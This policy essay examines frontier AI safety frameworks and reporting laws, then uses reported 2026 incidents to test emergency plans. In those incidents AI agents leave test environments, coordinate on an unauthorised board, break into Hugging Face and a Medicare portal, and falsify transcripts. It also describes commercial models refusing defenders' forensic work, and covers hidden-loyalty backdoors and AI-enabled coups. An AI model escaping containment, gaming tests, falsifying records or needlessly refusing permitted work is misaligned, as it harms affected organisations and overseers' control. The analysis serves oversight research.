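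*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites a similar problem in experiments on climate cooperation, where players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the danger point lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate. An unconfirmed threshold is a poor basis for asking rivals to slow down, though it may be enough for one company to protect its own model.

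### OpenAI's costlier test

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Under its framework, OpenAI would halt further development at this threshold until it had specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not specified any when it published the framework in 2025. In August, OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were ready (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,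 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were now sufficient for release.

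This is the best evidence so far that a threshold can slow a developer down, but the threshold was not the only reason for the two-week pause. OpenAI had also just learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it linked the pause to that incident. Smaller-scale training continued, so the pause was milder than the "halt" in the framework. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing Astra when it chose the safeguards and judged them good enough.

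### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, makes that promise conditional on what rivals do.

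Anthropic gives three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and no company could meet the highest requirements by itself. For the third, it cites a RAND report that calls security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states "currently not possible". The company could have kept the promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

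Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's promises to delay depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
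| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though it would strongly consider pausing |

The last row describes the situation in *AI 2027*, where the Chinese company is two months behind. Anthropic has also changed how it treats uncertainty. In May 2025, it added safeguards because the evidence about a model was unclear, but now its promise to delay no longer binds it when the evidence about its rivals is unclear.

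Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 3.0%. If its customers and staff move to the other three and raise their chances to 1.33% each, the combined chance returns to 3.9%. If the company that stopped was the most careful, the world also loses that company's safety research. The argument depends on how much of the work would move, which Anthropic does not estimate.

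Critics see the change as proof that competition weakens voluntary promises. Mengesha and colleagues argue that without verification and enforcement, companies tend to put keeping up with rivals ahead of their promises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that when one company weakens its triggers, the others have a reason to follow. Google DeepMind's framework already lets it judge the added risk of a release to be low if similar models with few safeguards are available. OpenAI also takes other companies' behaviour into account. If every developer reasons this way, each may be right about its own model while the total risk keeps rising.

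I put more weight on who judges than on the lost promise, because a promise is not useful if the company cannot keep it.

Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are careful enough. It has added some checks. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks other companies create. But it must seek an outside review only when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

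Other revisions also replaced fixed rules with judgment. In 2024 Anthropic swapped its pre-set tests for a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. In April 2026 it acknowledged that "many models already" met its threshold for new biological weapons, read literally, because they gave expert teams "significant help". In May it rewrote the threshold to require a model that can substitute for the world's few leading specialists. The new wording describes the danger better, but the company adopted it after its models had arguably met the old threshold.

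### Different companies, different alarms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often companies test, how large a buffer they keep, and whether the strongest response is to pause or to delete the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares two models released in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated it as having crossed its "High" threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but no commitment applied because Anthropic had dropped hacking from its list of thresholds in February. A company can still restrict a model voluntarily, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

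The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research also differ widely. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. One of OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. By METR's November estimate, Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That looks close to Anthropic's threshold and well short of this OpenAI threshold.

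*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum standard for hacking, which an auditor could check: any model that completes the simulated attack even once within a set computing budget should get stronger safeguards. The paper also tries to derive a limit from expected harm, and estimates that offering the most advanced models to the public adds about $68 billion a year in cyber damage. The inputs are mostly the researchers' own guesses, and the estimate excludes any benefit from defenders using AI. The researchers found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons, although the three companies' wording is fairly similar.

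### When prevention fails

Even identical thresholds would only guide what each developer does with its own model. Mengesha argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and leave the joint response unplanned. If a model escapes, the developer, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government may not discuss what to do together until the crisis is under way. RAND's players had the same problem when they tried to shut down infected machines.

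Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two companies each relying on the other to cut off a model's servers. An organisation could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act, which is meant to discourage empty promises.

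The registry would be most useful for arrangements that are easy to check, like a phone number that someone answers at night. The bond is harder to make work, because someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been reached. Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience shows how long that can stay unclear, and a company with money at stake would have a reason to keep it unclear.

### What the laws count as a catastrophe

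California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk but doesn't set capability thresholds. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

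California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the companies' own. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's covers threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems, and the company addresses the legal definition in a separate document. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall below both companies' thresholds.

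The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, requires more backward planning. Companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also search for other risks to the public and write scenarios for each serious one they find. The laws and the code set different deadlines for reporting an incident.

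| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. Audits could partly answer the objection that companies judge themselves, but an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting requirements rely on the government being able to work out who is responsible, contain the damage and repair it, but that the laws do not create those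 capabilities.

### A harm that is not on the list

If the criminal group that uses an AI agent to black out a country supervises the agent closely, the attack may fall outside California's definition no matter how many people die, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only AI acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition also leaves out small harms that add up. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, and hardly any single fraud would reach $1 billion.

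Another gap is in the reporting of near misses. Mengesha describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report the escape. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the loss of control caused death or injury, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's authorities might therefore not hear about the incident that would have given them the best warning.

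Companies deliberately leave some dangers off their lists. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This keeps the framework manageable but excludes slow harms and harms nobody yet knows how to test for. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to the company's other policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended at least keeping persuasion under study. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the same AI capability could cross a threshold there but not at OpenAI.

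The EU's requirement that companies search for further risks is a sensible response, but the search depends on their imagination and willingness to look. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest revision of that company's framework, similarly criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. A legislature could close another part of the gap by requiring a report whenever an advanced AI model contributes to harm above a certain size, whatever the cause. This would not prevent the first such incident, but regulators would learn of it and could add the danger to the list before another occurred.

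## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of earlier plans

In mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Researchers had already published several plans for an AI system that escapes human control. The break-ins did much less harm than the events those plans covered, but they make it possible to compare the safeguards planners asked for with what existed when something similar happened.

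### What the plans asked for

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined three emergencies and asked how the US government would detect and respond to each. In the first, a company uses an AI model to speed up its research tenfold. The safety team fears the model could soon hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data centre. Managers refuse to slow down because a less careful rival might catch up, and the company loses control of the model.

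The recommended safeguards follow from the story. Researchers at the company would notice the danger first, so officials should interview staff at the leading developers about once a month, place resident inspectors there, and run a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies. A dedicated unit would coordinate the response, with agreed triggers and regular drills. Within 48 hours of the warning signs, the government would halt development of the model, secure it against theft and bring experts together.

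RAND published two papers on the problem in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relied on developers' own tests, with little outside checking, and that there was no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommended escalation rules that companies rehearse, protection for whistleblowers, and fast, flexible containment. It also recommended that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered three things a government could do after a dangerous AI had spread around the world: set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or use a specialised AI to fight the first one. All three might fail and could do a lot of damage, which is a good reason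 to spend money on the earlier safeguards.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, worried that without a clear definition people would either raise false alarms or miss real ones. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt, and distinguished three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events.
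- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent, such as human extinction.

Researchers have a poor understanding of which AI capabilities lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues focus on where people use a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. They recommend giving it only the permissions it needs for its task.

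The plans offered much less help once control was lost. Gruetzemacher (2026) noted in May that very little research dealt with that stage. That same month, agents at OpenAI were already accessing the internet without permission.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

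*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The researchers think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part.

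Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with its public models and data. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI was running the agents but did not know what they had done. A security alert on July 19 led its investigators to the agents, and they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced it on July 21. The officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted fast attribution, which in this case took nine days from the start of the attack.

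Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on July 19.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another alert on June 27, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that this alert did not stop the tests. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had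 seen in May. The agents regained internet access the day the rebuilding finished.

Most of this account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and focused on July 7 to 13. The scope of their investigation did not include OpenAI's response.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

OpenAI's August report also disclosed intrusions affecting a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service that it did not name. Another incident, in Australia, became public in September.

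On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from documents the government gave to parliament.

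| Period | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach, which it finds by reviewing old runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knows but has not told Australia |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 | The agency that runs Medicare has an email from OpenAI, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies do not know |

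OpenAI had sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

The dates give a rough idea of how much each proposed safeguard could have shortened the delay. A specialist hotline might have saved most of the last nine days. A rule requiring companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, like the one New York is introducing, would have saved about 26 of the 29 days before that. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, more than half of the delay, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. To notice it sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they worked.

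The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the time that nobody's personal information appeared to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The incident might also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

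### Lawsuits and requests for information

In the United States, the states led the legal response. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI. California sued the company on November 16. Its complaint calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The complaint also alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026).

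No court has ruled on these claims. But if California is right, even a state with a reporting law has struggled to find out how many incidents there were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

In October, the European Commission disclosed that its AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office may not have the power to do much more. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain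 under human direction’*), and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### The plans against the events

The table compares the plans with the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, which have the fullest public record.

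| Safeguard | Had the plans proposed it? | Did it exist? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes: monitoring, outside tests, interviews with staff | Partly: OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on the ExploitGym tests | At Hugging Face, yes. At OpenAI, early warnings did not stop the tests, and the Medicare breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days |
| Notification | Yes: mandatory reporting and a specialist hotline | Partly: some reporting laws, and a public inbox in Australia | Hugging Face heard about a day after OpenAI made the connection. Australia waited 83 days for an email |
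| Responsible body | Yes: an emergency unit and clear roles | In Australia, yes. In the US, neither company's account mentions a federal unit taking charge | No: the Australian bodies learned nine days after the email |
| Power to stop the system | Yes: a halt within 48 hours, fast containment | Yes: OpenAI could end its own runs | Yes, but OpenAI used it about a week after the attack peaked |
| Repair afterwards | Only in general terms | Yes: ordinary security work | At Hugging Face, yes. OpenAI's first repair, finished on July 8, did not keep the agents off the internet |

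OpenAI could stop the agents because it still controlled the model and could end the runs. This provides little evidence about whether anyone could stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere, the case Wasil and colleagues feared. The break-ins also didn't test the government's power to order a halt, since OpenAI stopped the runs itself.

On Apollo's scale, both incidents look like deviations, the lowest degree. But the scale grades the damage and how hard it was to interrupt, so a near miss can score low. On July 19 the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* accounts for whether controls still work, and reserves its top level for cases in which corrective measures fail and people suffer harm on a large scale. OpenAI's first corrective measure failed, but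 its second worked. Planners should record both the damage and the state of the controls, because other agents that gain this kind of access may do more with it.

### Three failures that need different remedies

The earlier plans covered a powerful AI seizing control, a foreign state stealing a model, and people misusing one. None of them described hundreds of agents attacking an uninvolved company because a test contained impossible questions. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Working backwards from this suggests that an easy safeguard would be to let agents report that a task is impossible and reward them when they are right.

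Hugging Face's investigators ran into another problem that the plans had missed. They needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours. Model refusals, which protected the grid from criminals in the blackout example, hindered the defenders in this case, and the company now advises others to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

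Nobody had set up a direct line from an AI developer to the Australian officials who would need to act. Wasil and colleagues had proposed a hotline for the United States rather than Australia, but Australia had the same need. OpenAI's account also mentions no government inspectors on site. An OpenAI team knew about the unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so monthly interviews would have provided one or two chances to uncover it, but only if an interviewer reached that team and asked the right question.

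**Some safeguards existed but did not work.** OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still got out. It had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but nobody stopped the tests after the warning in May. It had also built monitors, but left them off for the tests that most needed them. The drills that Somani and colleagues recommended might have fixed these problems, but better scenarios would not have. For example, a company could give one team a fake warning and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a run.

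### Easy to foresee afterwards

California's lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". There is a good case that OpenAI should have expected some kind of escape, since it had already seen agents reach the internet and was testing their hacking skills with weaker safeguards. It is harder to argue that anyone should have foreseen that agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored.

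The warnings also look clearer now than they did in June. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs. At that scale, a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a million would raise thousands of false alarms. Judging how badly OpenAI handled the June alert would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and the company's summary does not include that number.

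Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors were tested on behaviour they had been adjusted to detect. A fairer test would use incidents the monitors' developers had never seen. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators evaluated, so the records a monitor reads are not fully reliable.

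Vague plans are the easiest to credit in hindsight. Somani and colleagues recommended improving the "reliability and validity" of benchmarks, which a generous reader could now take as a warning about impossible tasks. I would credit a recommendation only if it described a specific action that someone could have taken in 2025 and that could have changed the outcome. Monthly interviews meet that standard, as does Apollo's advice to remove any access an agent does not need. RAND's advice to foster a robust safety culture does not, although it may well be right.

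Even the specific recommendations have passed only a mild test. Nobody has reported deaths or lasting damage, and an attack that disabled hospitals would have tested every row of the table much harder. The match between plan and event is also partly luck. Wasil and colleagues wrote three scenarios, and the events of 2026 resemble parts of the first. If spies had stolen a model instead, people would now be praising the second scenario.

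### Changes made and changes promised

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. Alerts automatically page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule removes some of the doubt about who has to act, which contributed to the problems in May and June.

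In August, OpenAI was still moving risky work into more isolated environments and training agents to stop when a task is broken. Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases was a long-term goal. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, after much of the intrusion took place over a weekend.

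Governments have mostly responded by starting inquiries. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. According to the Australian Government, the country already had an AI Safety Institute that tests advanced models. The law could therefore do the most good by ensuring that the institute hears about the next incident sooner.

METR wants companies to log all such incidents and submit the most serious to investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is still a proposal, and outside investigators depend on companies to invite them. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators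 with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that risk.

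## Seizure of power with AI and safeguards that conflict with one another

The break-ins of 2026 strengthened the case for limiting powerful AI systems to a few trusted people and for giving somebody the power to switch them off. Planners arrive at those safeguards by imagining an AI system that escapes or a terrorist who misuses one. Planners who instead imagine a president or a company director using AI to take over the country would want almost the opposite, because that person may be one of the trusted few and may control the switch.

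### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how one person or a small group could seize control of an established democracy. The main obstacle has always been that plotters need many other people to cooperate. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases (Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

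AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle in three ways.

| Mechanism | Steps to a seizure of power | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one person | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader, then gives an illegal order that nobody is left to refuse | AI in the government and army must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
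| Hidden loyalties | Somebody at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. It passes its safety tests, gives its successors the same loyalty, and acts once the army depends on it | Audits, protection against tampering by insiders, and several suppliers for critical systems |
| Exclusive access | A few people use the strongest AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design until nobody else can stop them | Share strong systems with other parts of government and outside groups, and oversee how insiders use them |

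Suppose a coup will fail if any of 50 officers exposes it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model do the same jobs, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance is 95%. Using three unrelated models lowers it only to 86%. But if each model has a 50% chance of refusing, moving from one model to three cuts the plotters' chance of success from 50% to 12.5%. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps much more when the models are also likely to refuse.

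*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that outside audits rarely detected hidden loyalties that researchers had planted in models, while checks on the training data did better. An auditor would therefore need access to the training data, which only the developer can give, and the developer's own leaders may be the suspects.

Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no commander controls all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control over AI in a similar way works only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. Suppose a court, a parliament and an army unit can each order the shutdown of a leader's AI systems, but all three need the same cloud company to carry out the order. A leader who controls the company can block all three. A usurper can look for a step that the defences share, just as the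 planner in the blackout example looked for a step that the attackers' paths shared.

A plan built around a sudden coup could also miss a gradual seizure of power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. That process may never look like an emergency, so planners would need triggers for smaller changes, such as a leader removing the officials who oversee the government's AI.

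### Safeguards against three catastrophes

Restricting the strongest models to a few approved organisations makes them harder for a terrorist to get, but it also gives those organisations the exclusive access that a usurper needs. Releasing the models openly reverses both effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither approach is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether other people can challenge and correct decisions.

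Better control over AI can also help someone seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI with people's goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to escape, but it is also more useful to an operator who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off.

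The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* already contains this conflict. Giving OpenBrain its rivals' computing power reduces the danger from the AI, but it also puts half of the world's AI computing power under the control of one company and a small committee.

The grid compares six safeguards across three scenarios. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Safeguard | Terrorist misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power |
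|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the strongest models to approved organisations | Help | Help | Harm |
| Release the strongest models openly | Harm | Harm | Help |
| Make models obey whoever operates them | Harm | Help | Harm |
| Give the government power to switch off AI systems | Help | Help | Harm |
| Have outsiders monitor AI companies' internal use of models | No effect | Help | Help |
| Repair software in critical systems | Help | Help | Help |

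A planner who thought only about loss of control would adopt every safeguard in the grid except open release, but three of those five would help someone trying to seize power. Only outside monitoring and software repair do no harm in any column. Monitoring could reveal an agent escaping or a director giving an agent improper orders, though it does little about a terrorist who has downloaded a model. Repaired software is harder for anyone to break into, including criminals, a rogue AI and plotters trying to reach the army's networks.

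A safeguard's details can change its rating. A shutdown power that requires a judge's agreement is less useful to a usurper, while monitoring becomes harmful if the monitors report only to the president. Limits on release also protect less against loss of control than their rating in the grid implies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published the objection that some of the most serious future risks may come from AI that companies use internally, which rules about release do not cover. It also warned that when approval standards are unclear, good relations with the government may count as much as safety. That would give a usurper a way to pressure AI companies.

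### Barak's failed 2030

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a future, sometime in the 2030s, in which the arrival of AI as capable as people has gone very badly. He sorts the bad outcomes by which of two conflicting kinds of safeguard would help prevent them. Preventing some calls for more control, such as limits on models and on the sharing of research, while preventing others, especially the concentration of power, calls for wider distribution and more transparency.

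Misuse can be a reason to spread access to AI as well as to restrict it. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small hospital could afford AI agents that install updates and watch its network all night. Barak therefore puts at least as much weight on giving defenders good AI as on keeping it from attackers, but is less sure which side AI helps more in biology.

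Barak thinks that if things go badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of many failures. In one example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies keep it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and restricts all new models. The best AI now exists only inside companies and national security agencies. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

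A planner working backwards from the terrorist attack alone might well have recommended the restriction, which in this story helps cause the war. Deriving a safeguard from a mixture like this is also hard because its versions may have no necessary step in common. Barak responds by looking for measures that help in most cases: safer AI, stronger defences, laws that limit AI surveillance, strong AI for the bodies that oversee government, and policies that share the economic gains. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument casts some doubt on safer AI, since a more reliable model may also be more reliable for a usurper.

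Barak also disagrees with relying on models to refuse. A model in a classified facility has very little information about the outside world, so it may be unable to recognize when a task is part of a power grab, and officials will press for versions that refuse less. Barak would not want an AI that leaks secrets on its own judgment either. Refusing an obviously illegal order requires much less independence than leaking, so the safeguard Davidson and colleagues propose is still worth having. However, plotters could get around it by dividing a coup into tasks that each look routine.

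Barak proposes instead that AI monitor both AI and officials. A monitor can read every document, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could trust it with secrets it would not show a human inspector. The proposal works only if the monitor does not side with the system it watches. Barak argues that current models may cheat at a task but do not secretly pursue unrelated goals together. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his claim, because the agents' aim seems to have been related to their test. But they also cooperated without permission, and some falsified records that a monitor would have to read.

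### When intrusive prevention might be justified

Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. The best argument for going much further is Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless governments get far better at stopping individuals from causing mass harm and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. To illustrate the hypothesis, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

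The argument assumes that a small number of people would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them in a world of eight billion. Police who stop 99% of them still leave 80 attackers. To leave fewer than one, police would have to stop more than 99.9875%. Punishment would not deter these people, and a government cannot ban the glass and batteries they would use.

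Reducing the number of willing attackers helps less than one might expect. Suppose devastation would take between one and 10,000 attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands in that range. With 10,000 willing attackers, devastation is certain. Halving their number moves it down by 0.3 of a band (log₁₀ 2), so the risk falls by 0.3/4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom gives a range of 5% to 10% for the same reason.

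The remaining option is to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", people wear cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. The system would have to exist before the danger appeared, because it would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that a government could build it early and leave most of it switched off.

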